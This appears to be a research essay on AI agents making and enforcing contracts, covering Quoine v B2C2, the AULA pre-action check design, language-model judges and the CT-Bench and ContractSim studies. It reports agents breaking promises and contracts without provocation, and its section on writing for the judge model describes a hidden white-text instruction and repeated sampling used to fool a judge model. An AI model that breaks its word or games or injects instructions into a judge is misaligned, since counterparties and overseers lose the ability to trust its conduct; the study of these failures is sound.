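A project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute may have an effect sooner, because it offers contract terms that businesses can adopt without waiting for a legislature. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, provide a working draft dated 28 May, which the institute had not yet approved. It gives parties three ways to define an "unexpected outcome". Suppose B's owner told its agent to pay no more than $14 a page, and the agent agreed to $16:

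- *The action falls outside limits in the contract.* The price is not unexpected unless S and B's contract sets a ceiling.
- *The parties could not reasonably have expected the action.* A price of $16 is probably not strange enough.
- *The action departs from limits the user set in accordance with the contract.* The price is unexpected, even if S never saw the limit.

The last definition could protect B but harm S, even if S did nothing wrong. It would be fairer if B's agent had to show its spending limit to S before the deal, for example with a signed payment mandate.

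### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a deal between programs at an absurd price. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed almost no human involvement. The software based its prices on other traders' orders. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, also programmed it to offer Ether for sale at 10 bitcoins each when there were too few orders to work from.

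On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the standing orders on its exchange to match. The program lost access to outside market prices, so orders on the exchange thinned out. This disrupted the exchange's automatic check on customers who had borrowed Ether. On 19 April the exchange's software closed two customers' positions by buying Ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price.

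The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins per Ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 gave up about 309 Ether, worth about 12 bitcoins at that rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoins. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk warning on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that no term gave Quoine the right to cancel these trades. Quoine was technically able to reverse the trades, but it broke its contract by doing so.

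Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had thought they were buying near the market price. Four of the five judges disagreed. They reasoned that the ordinary law of mistake requires a mistake about a term of the trades, and that the customers had been wrong only about how the exchange would work.

The majority added that Quoine would have lost even if this had been the right kind of mistake, because it also had to show that B2C2 knew, or should have known, of the mistake, and it had not. Software cannot know anything, and B2C2's program was deterministic, so the majority looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote it until the trades. The test was whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and in order to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and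 protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the trades stood. The judgment did not decide how much Quoine owed.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself suspected a fault and emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let the reversal stand because B2C2 would lose only a windfall.

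The majority's rule lets traders rely on completed trades, which matters when a buyer may resell within seconds. But it can reward a programmer for not thinking about what might go wrong. The majority limited this risk by also considering what a programmer ought to have known. Even so, Boonen's failure to think through the circumstances in detail helped B2C2.

### When nobody programmed the price

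Now suppose B's agent misreads a price list and offers S $2,500 a page, and S's agent, a language model, accepts. The company that trained the model has never heard of S or B, and S's owner told it only to "get a good price". Neither the company nor the owner chose to accept $2,500, so a judge who looks for a programmer's knowledge of the mistake may find none.

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". Hoffman thinks the case was relatively easy because the software was deterministic, so a court could check the programmer's knowledge against it. A language model has no such fixed instructions for a court to inspect.

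Part of the decision still applies, because the majority took into account anything that the person running a program learns before the contract forms. If S's owner watches S exploit buyers' typing errors for a week and leaves it running, the owner has the knowledge that Boonen lacked. An instruction such as "accept quickly if the buyer seems to have made a mistake" would also be strong evidence of that knowledge, even though it is a prompt and not code.

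Lord Mance's test fits this case better because it doesn't need a programmer. Any translator who saw a price of $2,500 a page would suspect an error. Article 8 of the Model Law leads to a similar answer because it depends on what S's owner could reasonably have known. According to UNCITRAL, the drafters also considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances of its use, but left this to judges.

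S's log might contain the line "this price is clearly an error, accept before they notice". Even someone who doubts that such text shows why the model acted should hesitate to let S keep the money. Hoffman's draft clause stops the parties from using logs to interpret their deal, but it lets them use logs to prove fraud.

### English law and the reasonable coder

Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) argued that two programs might not be able to form a contract under English law. A person can make an automated offer to the world, as the owner of a car-park ticket machine does. But acceptance traditionally needs an act of human will, and two offers that cross do not form a contract. Exchanges avoid the problem because their rules turn matching orders into contracts. The law firm wanted policymakers to settle the question for everyone else.

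In November 2021, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government that existing law could support smart legal contracts without a new statute (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021), though judges would need to develop some parts of it step by step.

The Commission expected few new problems with the most common arrangement, where code carries out a contract written in prose. Slaughter and May reported that the Commission saw harder questions about contracts written entirely in code, but thought businesses were unlikely to use them because commercial deals are too complex and nuanced. That prediction may be less accurate for agents, which can read code about as easily as prose.

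The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts* (2021) proposed interpreting a coded term by asking what it would mean to "a reasonable person with knowledge and understanding of code". That meaning can differ from what the computer did. Suppose S and B's program plainly provides for $10 a page, but a fault in the ledger's software makes it pay S only $80 for 80 pages. Such a person would read the term as requiring $800, so S could claim the other $720.

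This test wouldn't help S with the day's grace that the program leaves out. S would have to ask a court for rectification, the correction of a document that fails to record what both parties agreed.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* reports the Commission's concern that nobody may be able to make such a correction on an immutable ledger. Even then, a judge can order B's owner to send S another $200.

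A payment that is final on the ledger may therefore not be final in law. Clifford Chance explains that if an English contract is void, a transfer under it normally fails too, with exceptions for land and some financial markets. German law treats the contract and the transfer separately, so the transfer can be valid even if the contract is void. Supporters of "code is law" would need a rule like the German one that also barred claims for repayment.

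The Commission also urged parties to agree who bears the risk of faulty code and how the code relates to any prose, according to PoliticsHome's *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*. A clause under which the code performs the deal and the prose governs disputes would settle how the two relate, but not who bears the risk of faulty code.

### Checking an act before it happens

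Courts and arbitrators usually act after a loss has occurred. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register each agent to a legally responsible person and check each of the agent's actions against the relevant contracts before the action takes effect.

A component called the legal interlock would do the checking. If B's agent tried to pay S $1,000, the interlock would:

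1. confirm that this is the registered agent
2. apply B's internal rules, such as a spending limit, and the clauses that B shares with S
3. allow the payment, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to a central control system
4. record the verdict, the time and the version of the clauses it used.

If a clause has no coded version, a "semantic evaluator" chosen by the parties would by default interpret it while the agent is acting. S and B could have it decide whether pages are of publishable quality. A machine-learning component may block an action or call for human approval, but it may never allow an action that the rules would deny.

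That restriction makes sense for an agent that might empty a bank account, but when the action under review is B's payment, it favors B over S, because an evaluator that wrongly rejects good pages delays S's money. The interlock can also prevent B from paying too much, but it can't make S translate the missing 20 pages, so B would still need a court or a deposit for that.

For important actions, such as payments, the parties can require approval from both interlocks. Each interlock supplies part of a digital credential, and the payment goes through only when both parts are combined. If the two sides run incompatible software, the contract's prose governs.

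AULA is still a design, and its paper lists empirical validation among the open questions. The closest evidence it cites comes from researchers at Flinders University, who put a layer of fixed rules around four leading models that gave public-sector advice. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. But the tests covered single answers, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations.

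### A language model as the judge

A judge model could make the five faulty pages worth disputing. If reading them costs $1 instead of $150, B's 80% chance of recovering $50 easily justifies the expense. S and B then have to decide how far to trust the model's reading.

Yonathan Arbel and Hoffman made the best-known case for using such models in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They gave language models the disputed wording from the actual agreements in well-known contract disputes. One dispute was over whether insurance exclusions for "flood" covered the water that broke through New Orleans's levees after Hurricane Katrina. They argued that models can help a judge find the ordinary meaning of words in context, measure ambiguity, fill gaps, and estimate how much weight to give a piece of outside evidence.

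The proposal is attractive because a model can read the whole negotiation in seconds, which gives a court less reason to exclude earlier messages. A model could also replace the large public surveys that Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz recommended, if its answers matched the public's.

Two sets of tests in 2025 suggested that large language models often interpret legal text unreliably. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models' interpretations depended heavily on how the question was phrased, how the answer was extracted and which model was used. *Not Ready for the Bench*, by Purushothama, Min and colleagues, found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

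Newer models outperform the ones in these tests and may be more consistent. But the model that judged code for Goel and colleagues raised many false alarms, and B could profit if a judge model were similarly biased towards finding fault with good pages.

Human judges are also an imperfect standard. They disagreed about the insurance terms that Solan and colleagues tested, so a model that gives mixed answers about such terms may be reflecting a real ambiguity. Someone who asks the model only once may miss that ambiguity and wrongly treat the answer as settled.

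S and B could instead ask the judge model the question in 20 different wordings. If it calls the pages publishable 19 times, the result probably doesn't depend on the phrasing. If it calls them publishable only 11 times, S and B should treat the term as ambiguous and look at trade custom or the burden of proof, rather than decide for S by 11 votes to 9.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose fixing the model and the prompt at signing. This stops either side from choosing a favourable wording after a dispute begins. But if the wording affects the verdict, S and B have an incentive to bargain over the prompt as hard as over the price.

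In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched such a system, an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. It analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. A similar service would suit S and B's dispute, because the dispute is small and the evidence consists of files. Human review leaves a person responsible for the award, but a reviewer who starts from a fluent draft may miss errors they would have avoided by deciding the case themselves.

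### Writing for the judge model

When the parties know which model will judge them, they can tailor their writing to influence its verdict. In the crudest method, S hides an instruction in a translated file, for example in white text, telling any model that reads the file to approve it. A careful platform can convert files to plain text and tell the judge model to ignore instructions in the evidence, but a cleverly worded passage may still affect the verdict.

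S can also do this without hiding anything. Suppose the judge model wrongly accepts 2% of poor translations, and S can run the same model privately. S generates 50 poor versions of a page and submits one that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A judge model that looks 98% reliable on ordinary bad pages could therefore let most of S's bad pages through. The model's errors won't be fully independent, which would probably lower that share, but S could also learn which features the model scores highly and add them to its pages.

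S's agent could use the same trick on the contract before signing, by trying 100 versions of the quality clause and proposing one that looks neutral to B but leads the judge model to rule in S's favour. B can guard against this by running the model too. If both sides use the model to test the clause on a few sample pages and attach the agreed verdicts to the contract, the deal becomes clearer.

To judge the pages, S and B could agree on a list of models and pick one at random after S delivers. S would then have to satisfy every model on the list to be sure of passing. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, so B should still pay a human translator to read an occasional page.

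## Do language-model agents cooperate better under code or under natural language?

A judge model costs so little to run that S and B might not write a contract. They could keep their chat and have the model reread it whenever they need to know what they agreed. Or they could have a model turn the chat into a short list of terms that software can apply. Wyse and colleagues compared these approaches in CT-Bench, a board game for language models. The coded list did better on average, but it isn't certain from the experiment that the code was the reason.

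### Chips, squares and promises

CT-Bench adapts Colored Trails, an older game for studying bargaining. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green, seven of the other squares are red, and seven are blue. A player moves one square at a time and gives up a chip that matches the colour of the square it enters. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips.

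A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. A player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that pays for all six itself keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores

20 + 5 × 10 = 70.

The best possible total for the two players is 140. Wyse and colleagues divide each game's total by 140 and call the result the normalised joint reward.

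They used 80 boards of three types:

- On 20 *independent* boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 *mutually dependent* boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 *asymmetric* boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

The prompt told each model that it was a selfish agent and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. It also gave each player's best route across the board and the chips required, so the models didn't have to work out the routes themselves.

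In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to spend chips on a certain number of each other's later moves, and they can later refuse to do so. Once Red has reached the goal with Blue's help, it saves 5 points for every red chip it refuses to spend on Blue's moves. S faces the same temptation when it holds B's $1,000 and hasn't translated anything yet. Without a contract, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises in the game.

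### Three contracts

In the other versions, the players first have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. If they fail to agree, they play without one. If they agree, they can still make ordinary promises later about anything the contract leaves out.

The contract that did best covers particular squares, or tiles. It works as follows:

1. The players discuss which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf.
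2. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns their deal into structured data. Each entry names a square, the player that pays, the player that moves and the colour of the chip.
3. Both players see the data and must accept it.
4. When a player moves onto a listed square, software takes the chip from the other player. If that player has no such chip, it scores zero for the whole game.

This makes the deal a formal contract without the agents having to write any code.

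A second coded contract, a payment-transfer contract, transfers points instead of chips. Each player offers the other between 0 and 20 points, payable if the player making the offer reaches the goal. The judge again writes the data, both players confirm it, and software moves the points at the end. The contract gives each player a reason to help the other finish, but players can still break promises to pay for moves.

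The players negotiate over squares for the natural-language contract just as they do for the coded one. Once they agree, their full, unsummarised conversation becomes the contract. At each later move, the judge rereads it and decides whether the deal covers that move. If it does, software takes the chip from the other player, so the natural-language contract is as binding as the coded one.

One published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red and Blue, shows what the judge may have to read. Red first offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue pointed out the mistake but wrongly claimed that it could finish alone. Red's "final offer" left out a red square that Blue needed and offered a red chip for the green goal. Blue corrected both errors, and they settled on six squares. They then confirmed a coded contract. If the conversation had been the contract, the judge would have had to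 recognise at every move that the last list replaced two earlier ones.

### Results with breakable promises

Six models played against copies of themselves on all 80 boards. The averages were:

| Arrangement | Normalised joint reward | Both players finished | Players agreed on a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | – |
| Coded tiles | 0.89 | 79% | 80% |
| Coded points | 0.78 | 62% | 92% |
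| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 87% |

The difference was greatest on the mutually dependent boards. On those boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded tiles and 46% with a natural-language contract. Players therefore did worse with a binding natural-language contract than with breakable promises alone.

Code alone doesn't explain why the coded tile contracts did well, because the points contract was just as formal and barely changed the result. One reason may be that the points contract's incentives were often too weak. Each move uses one chip, worth 5 points. If Red will receive 10 points when Blue finishes, Red gains by giving Blue a chip for one last move, but only breaks even if Blue needs two. The models still broke 30% of their promises under points contracts. Under a tile contract, the software takes the chip whether or not the player still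 wants to help.

### Who gained on the unequal boards?

On asymmetric boards, coded tiles raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's, even though Red was supposed to cooperate only if it benefited.

Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six moves and score 70, while Blue needs one red chip. Red's score drops to 65 if it pays for that chip and gets nothing back, and returns to 70 if Blue pays for one of Red's moves in exchange. Red gains only if Blue pays for two moves, which leaves Red with 75 and Blue with 65. For that, Red must find a new route across two blue squares and negotiate for both. The models seldom did this. In 49% of coded-tile contracts on these boards, each player paid for the same number of squares.

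Points made it easier for Red to get something in return for its help. In one negotiation, Red offered Blue one red chip for 18 points, and Blue agreed. On six-move routes, this would leave Red with 83 points and Blue with 57, which is still far better for Blue than zero. But points contracts could be very one-sided. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive any points. On boards where neither player had the stronger position, Red, which always opened the negotiation, secured around 60% of the points.

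Wyse and colleagues also counted how often both players on an asymmetric board beat the score they could have reached without interacting. This never happened without a contract, but it happened in 6% of games with coded tiles, 9% with natural language and 10% with coded points. Coded tiles produced the highest total score, but they were no better than the other contracts at making a deal worthwhile for both sides.

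### The average hides opposite effects

The contracts affected the six models very differently. This table gives their normalised joint reward across all boards, along with the share of promises they broke when they had no contract:

| Model | Promises broken | No contract | Coded tiles | Coded points | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
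| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Coded tiles beat natural language for every model, although Llama Scout's margin is too small to mean much. The advantage of coded tiles over no contract comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, since the other three models' results differed by 0.02 or less.

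Natural-language contracts helped the three models that did worst without a contract and hurt the three that did best. The difference was largest on the mutually dependent boards, where a perfect game gives each player an average of 70 points. Qwen-3-30B averaged only 5.8 without a contract, because its copies broke nearly all their promises. Natural language raised its score to 42.5 and coded tiles to 50.0. Haiku averaged the full 70.0 without a contract, but only 39.1 with natural language and 65.0 with coded tiles.

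Two copies of Haiku kept their word without a contract, so they had nothing to gain from one. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found a similar result in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but a player that cooperates alone does badly. Of the remedies they tested, only contracts failed to solve this game for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. A contract adds terms that an agent can misread, so it is worth using only if it prevents a worse problem.

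S and B usually won't know in advance whether they will behave like the Haiku pair or the Qwen pair. Wyse and colleagues tested mixed pairs, matching GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen on the mutually dependent boards.

Without a contract, Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first. It averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. A natural-language contract raised GPT-4.1's average to 25.8, and coded tiles raised it to 48.5. Coded tiles also raised Qwen's average, to 65.2.

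Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 broke 28 of its 109. Averaged over both playing orders, GPT-4.1 scored 70.0 without a contract and Haiku scored 61.8. Coded tiles made the scores almost equal, at 59.5 for GPT-4.1 and 60.4 for Haiku, but only because GPT-4.1 lost about 10 points. Haiku's score fell slightly despite the protection against broken promises. With natural language, both scores fell to between 42 and 44.

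An agent that deals with strangers may still prefer a coded contract. With one, GPT-4.1 does about 10 points worse when its partner is Haiku but about 45 points better when its partner is Qwen.

### Why did the conversation do worse?

Wyse and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents did after agreeing to a contract. On a mutually dependent board, the players need four chips from each other in total. Coded-tile and natural-language contracts both covered about 2.6 squares a game, so the players usually had to arrange the rest with ordinary promises. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements a game and accepted 1.4 under coded tiles, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural language.

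These numbers fit the explanation quite well. Adding 1.4 arrangements to 2.6 covered squares gives the 4.0 that the players need, while adding 0.7 gives only 3.3. This is only a rough check, because an arrangement can cover several moves and a player can break it.

The models' written reasoning supports this. When a model declined a further arrangement, it cited the existing contract in 94% of cases under natural language and 74% under coded tiles. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the natural-language contract led models to rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. For example, S and B might settle terms for three of the four weeks, then refuse to discuss the fourth because they already have a contract.

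They also ran a version in which players swap chips on the spot. Nobody has to trust a promise in this version, so a contract should matter less. Coded tiles indeed raised the normalised joint reward only from 0.81 without a contract to 0.84, while natural-language contracts lowered it to 0.73. The drop was larger on mutually dependent boards, from 0.93 without a contract to 0.64 with a natural-language one. Players again traded less under natural language than under coded tiles.

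But the results for individual models in this version suggest that reluctance to trade is only part of the explanation. It fits the results for Llama Maverick well. Across all boards, that model made 3.3 trades a game under coded tiles and 0.8 under natural language, and the share of games in which both players finished fell from 84% to 57%. Qwen-3-30B, however, made more trades under natural language than under coded tiles (2.6 a game compared with 1.3), yet the share of games in which both players finished fell from 61% to 26%. Qwen-3-235B also traded slightly more under natural language and finished less often. The trade counts for the Qwen models are uncertain, but neither shows the drop in trading that the explanation requires.

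### A summary and a second signature

The coded contract differed from the natural-language contract in more than notation. Before play began, the judge reduced the deal to a list, and both players checked and accepted it. The natural-language contract had neither step, and either step could have helped even if the list had been in plain English.

A list makes gaps easier to see. If Blue needs two red chips and the list contains one, Blue can see that it needs to arrange another. In a long conversation with several abandoned offers, Blue could easily count a square that Red offered and later withdrew. The coded list also remained available to the players throughout the game, whereas Wyse and colleagues mention only the judge rereading the conversation.

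The second acceptance may have stopped some bad deals. Players ended up with a contract in 87% of natural-language games and 80% of coded-tile games, although both began with the same kind of negotiation. In the version with swaps, the figures were 89% and 73%. Some players that had agreed in conversation probably changed their minds when they saw the terms set out. Players that turned down a flawed contract could still cooperate in the usual way.

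*Use Your Words*, a student project by Schiavone at the University of Toronto, shows that a summary doesn't have to be code. One model summarised a negotiation in a fixed prose template, and every player received the summary as a contract that nobody enforced. Gemini Flash 2.0 without reasoning cooperated in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma only with this contract. The project used only two old models and three runs. The players without a contract also hadn't negotiated, so the effect of the summary can't be separated from the effect of the negotiation.

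Adding one more contract to CT-Bench would help separate these explanations. After negotiating, the players would confirm a short list of terms in plain English, and the judge would apply it at each move. If that contract did as well as coded tiles, the benefit would come from summarizing and confirming the terms. If it did as badly as the unedited conversation, the case for code would be much stronger. Until then, CT-Bench supports only the narrower conclusion that a confirmed list of terms works better than an unedited conversation.

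Whatever form S and B choose, one of them should write out the final terms, and both should check them before B pays anything.

### Did the judge misread the deal?

Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge approved and found three errors, a rate of 0.26%. This suggests that the natural-language contract didn't fail because the judge often misread the conversations. In each error, the judge confused a square with a nearby one in the contract. For example, it let Blue move at Red's expense to the first square of a row when the deal covered only the second and third.

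This check covered only moves that the judge approved, so it can't reveal wrong refusals. Those are more damaging, because they could leave a player stranded without the chip it had bargained for. The gap between 46% and 79% amounts to about 40 of 120 games (20 mutually dependent boards for each of six models), and one wrong refusal in each of those 40 games would be enough to produce it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the judge didn't often refuse moves that the deal covered. In the version with swaps, players made about 2.6 moves a game at the other player's expense under both coded tiles and natural language. Frequent wrong refusals should have made that number lower under natural language, unless those deals were more generous to begin with. Checking a sample of refused moves would settle the question.

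The results are also less certain for natural language than for the other contracts. Most models played each board only once with each contract. When Wyse and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five runs per board, the share of games that both players finished shifted by 10 percentage points for natural language and by about 3 or less for the coded contracts. The ranking of the contracts stayed the same.

All six models date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The newer models should be better at keeping track of which offer replaced which, so the conversation may now be less of a handicap. Those in CoopEval made good use of enforced payment contracts, but CoopEval didn't compare code with prose.

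### Enforced code against unenforced words

Huang and colleagues compared code and natural language using somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4. In the natural-language condition, the models discussed and voted on a contract they knew nobody would enforce. In the code condition, a separate agent turned the agreed text into a Python program that carried out the terms. The two conditions therefore differed in enforcement as well as form, whereas CT-Bench enforced both of its tile contracts.

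The table shows how close the models came, as a percentage, to the best joint outcome in the one-shot games with hidden effort:

| Game | Instruction | No contract | Unenforced words | Enforced code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Stag hunt | Maximise your own payoff | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Stag hunt | None | 28 | 94 | 82 |

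Among models told to be selfish, enforced code did clearly better on average than unenforced natural-language agreements, although GPT-5.4 Mini did better with natural language in both games. When Huang and colleagues left out any instruction about whose payoff to maximise, the natural-language agreements did at least as well as the code. These models seem to have needed an agreement about what to do more than they needed enforcement. An owner who tells an agent to care only about its own profit may therefore also need enforced contracts.

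In a longer game, the code did worse. The agents shared a pond and decided each month how many fish to catch, and the remaining fish reproduced. When the fish stock recovered at a known rate, natural-language contracts raised the group's total gain by about 32 units compared with no contract, while code lowered it by about 28. When the rate was unpredictable, natural language still raised the gain by about 30 units, and code made no clear difference.

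The agents had written catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and the program applied them exactly. When a coded contract was provably wasteful, the agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. Under the unenforced contract, an agent could exceed a limit that was too strict. This may be an advantage of weak enforcement rather than of natural language, since a judge who strictly applied the same limits written in prose would have caused the same waste. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how faithfully the programs reproduced the agreed text.

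### A board without surprises

In the fishing game, a poor rule could keep doing harm for months. A coded contract in CT-Bench has no comparable chance to go wrong, because the players can see every square, chip and route before they sign, and nothing changes afterwards. They could write a complete contract by listing the four chips they need from each other, which S and B can't do.

The terms are also much clearer than most of those in the translation deal, because a pair of coordinates identifies exactly one square. The judge in CT-Bench had to find the agreed terms in a messy conversation, but it never had to decide what a phrase like "publishable quality" required. Its low error rate is therefore little evidence of how it would handle the five pages with wrong terminology. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on vaguer language, using 138 questions based on real insurance contracts,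 and concluded that large-scale pretraining doesn't prepare them well enough to judge the ordinary meaning of words.

Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that coded terms may do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome. Suppose a square changed from red to blue after the players had signed. The coded contract would still supply a red chip, now useless. A judge reading the conversation might see that Red had meant to get Blue across that square, and require Red to supply a blue chip instead. But Red has few blue chips or none, and the judge might decide that Red had never agreed to find one. CT-Bench can't show which kind of contract would work better in such cases, because its squares never change colour. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues tested agents in a less predictable setting, a supply contract with uncertain prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. They relied on the agents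 to honour the contract voluntarily.

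## Do language-model agents keep natural-language contracts that nobody enforces?

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues built ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary English and then have 11 weeks to carry it out. No court, judge model or deposit makes them do so.

The caterer makes pizza, pasta and soup from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered ones. The customer has $200 to spend and needs at least one of each dish per delivery. The caterer starts with $20 or $40, so it needs more money before it can cook much. After signing, the two can't talk, renegotiate or get a refund.

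Six versions of the game differ in how much can go wrong and how much the dishes are worth. In the two hardest, ingredient prices change from one delivery to the next, a caterer that orders six units may receive only three, and leftovers can spoil. The caterer sees all of this, but the customer sees only which dishes arrive.

The caterer has to order two units of an ingredient to be sure of getting one. The ingredients for a pizza cost $6 on average, or $12 with double orders, and in one of the hard versions a pizza is worth exactly $12 to the customer. The caterer can use some of the surplus later, but guaranteeing a full delivery every time still removes much of the gain. The two sides can often do better with a contingency clause that covers short deliveries.

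### Scoring a contract written in prose

To measure whether agents keep a contract, the researchers need an exact account of what keeping it means. They start from policies, which are complete plans for how to act in every situation. A contract then stands for a set of joint policies, each consisting of one plan for the customer and one for the caterer. A joint policy belongs to the set if

P(the terms are met when both follow their plans) ≥ 1 − ε.

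Sajja and colleagues count a pair of plans as compliant if it has at least a 95% probability of meeting the terms (ε = 0.05).

Suppose S starts each week's translation on Wednesday and has a 2% chance of missing Friday's deadline. It meets all four deadlines with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%. Compliance depends on the plan's chance of success, so this plan doesn't comply even if every page happens to arrive on time. If starting on Tuesday cuts the weekly risk to 1%, the probability rises to about 96% and the plan complies.

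A contingency clause fits this scheme because the terms can depend on what has already happened. "Deliver 100 pages by Friday, or deliver the missing pages next week for $2 less each" is one requirement that S can meet in two ways. An incomplete contract can leave choices open, so that the set contains many different plans. It can also lead to a situation in which no action meets the terms, such as when the upload folder is full on Friday night.

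Somebody must decide which events satisfy each term, such as "publishable quality", before any probability can be calculated. ContractSim avoids this problem by telling the agents to state every price, quantity and payment as a number.

Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, then converts each contract into a list of prices, a delivery schedule and a payment schedule. It also looks for four fallback clauses:

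- **Substitution:** the caterer may replace missing dishes with others of equal value.
- **Payment deduction:** the customer takes the value of missing dishes off the next payment.
- **Rollover:** the caterer adds missing dishes to the next delivery.
- **Termination:** after a breach, the other side may stop performing for good.

The model has to leave a field blank if the contract doesn't settle it. It skips any other remedy, so a late fee, for example, would not affect the scores. The researchers checked all the final agreements by hand and found that the model had read them all correctly. The agents had made this easy, though, by writing their terms as numbers and leaving out the optional clauses.

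The check also found mistakes in the contracts themselves. Of 1,403 proposals, 160 exceeded the customer's budget and 45 contained sums that didn't add up. Four of the contracts that agents accepted also had sums that didn't add up. If a contract's unit prices imply $180 but its payments total $175, someone has to decide which figure counts.

### Three model contractors

Sajja and colleagues compare the language models with three programs:

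- The *complier* earns as much as it can while keeping the contract, even if the other side breaks it.
- The *exploiter* does whatever pays best against a complier. In ContractSim, it pays nothing or delivers nothing from the start.
- The *conditional complier* keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops performing.

If B were a conditional complier, it would pay $1,000 each Monday until S missed a deadline that the contract didn't excuse. Sajja and colleagues treat conditional compliance as the standard for a good contractor, because a conditional complier is honest but not easy to exploit. They also value a contract by what each side can expect to earn if both are conditional compliers.

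### Agents agree easily but plan badly for trouble

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, and each pairing negotiated three times in each of the six versions. They agreed in 159 of the 162 negotiations.

Of these contracts, 77.4% met the 95% threshold, so a careful caterer could expect to fulfil them. Both sides could expect to gain from 84.9% of the contracts. In the rest, about one in seven, an agent signed a deal that would leave its owner no better off, and usually worse off, than no deal.

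Most of the bad deals came from the hard versions. When little or nothing could go wrong, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the version with high uncertainty and low-value dishes, only three of nine pairings did.

No agent added a substitution, deduction or rollover clause unprompted, although such clauses could have raised both sides' earnings without making the contract harder to keep. The agents did add them when the prompt suggested it, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil. A badly chosen clause can also do harm, as when the researchers added payment deductions without rollover to 60 contracts of their own and 18 of the contracts stopped benefiting both sides.

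The models also did worse than a simple program that starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and makes random changes to the other side's last offer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Sajja and colleagues plotted the program's best contracts from many runs with different settings but averaged each pair of models over three negotiations. Still, the program's results prove that good deals were available in the hard versions, even to negotiators that kept their information private.

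### Who breaks the contract?

To test performance separately from negotiation, the researchers wrote 180 contracts and gave them to new agents. Each model played both roles against the three programs. The table shows what happened when the model's partner was the conditional complier, which never acted in bad faith. A breach counts as unprovoked if the partner hadn't broken the contract earlier.

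| Role | Agent | Games with an unprovoked breach | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $347.10 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $355.80 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $366.10 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0.0% | $343.80 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
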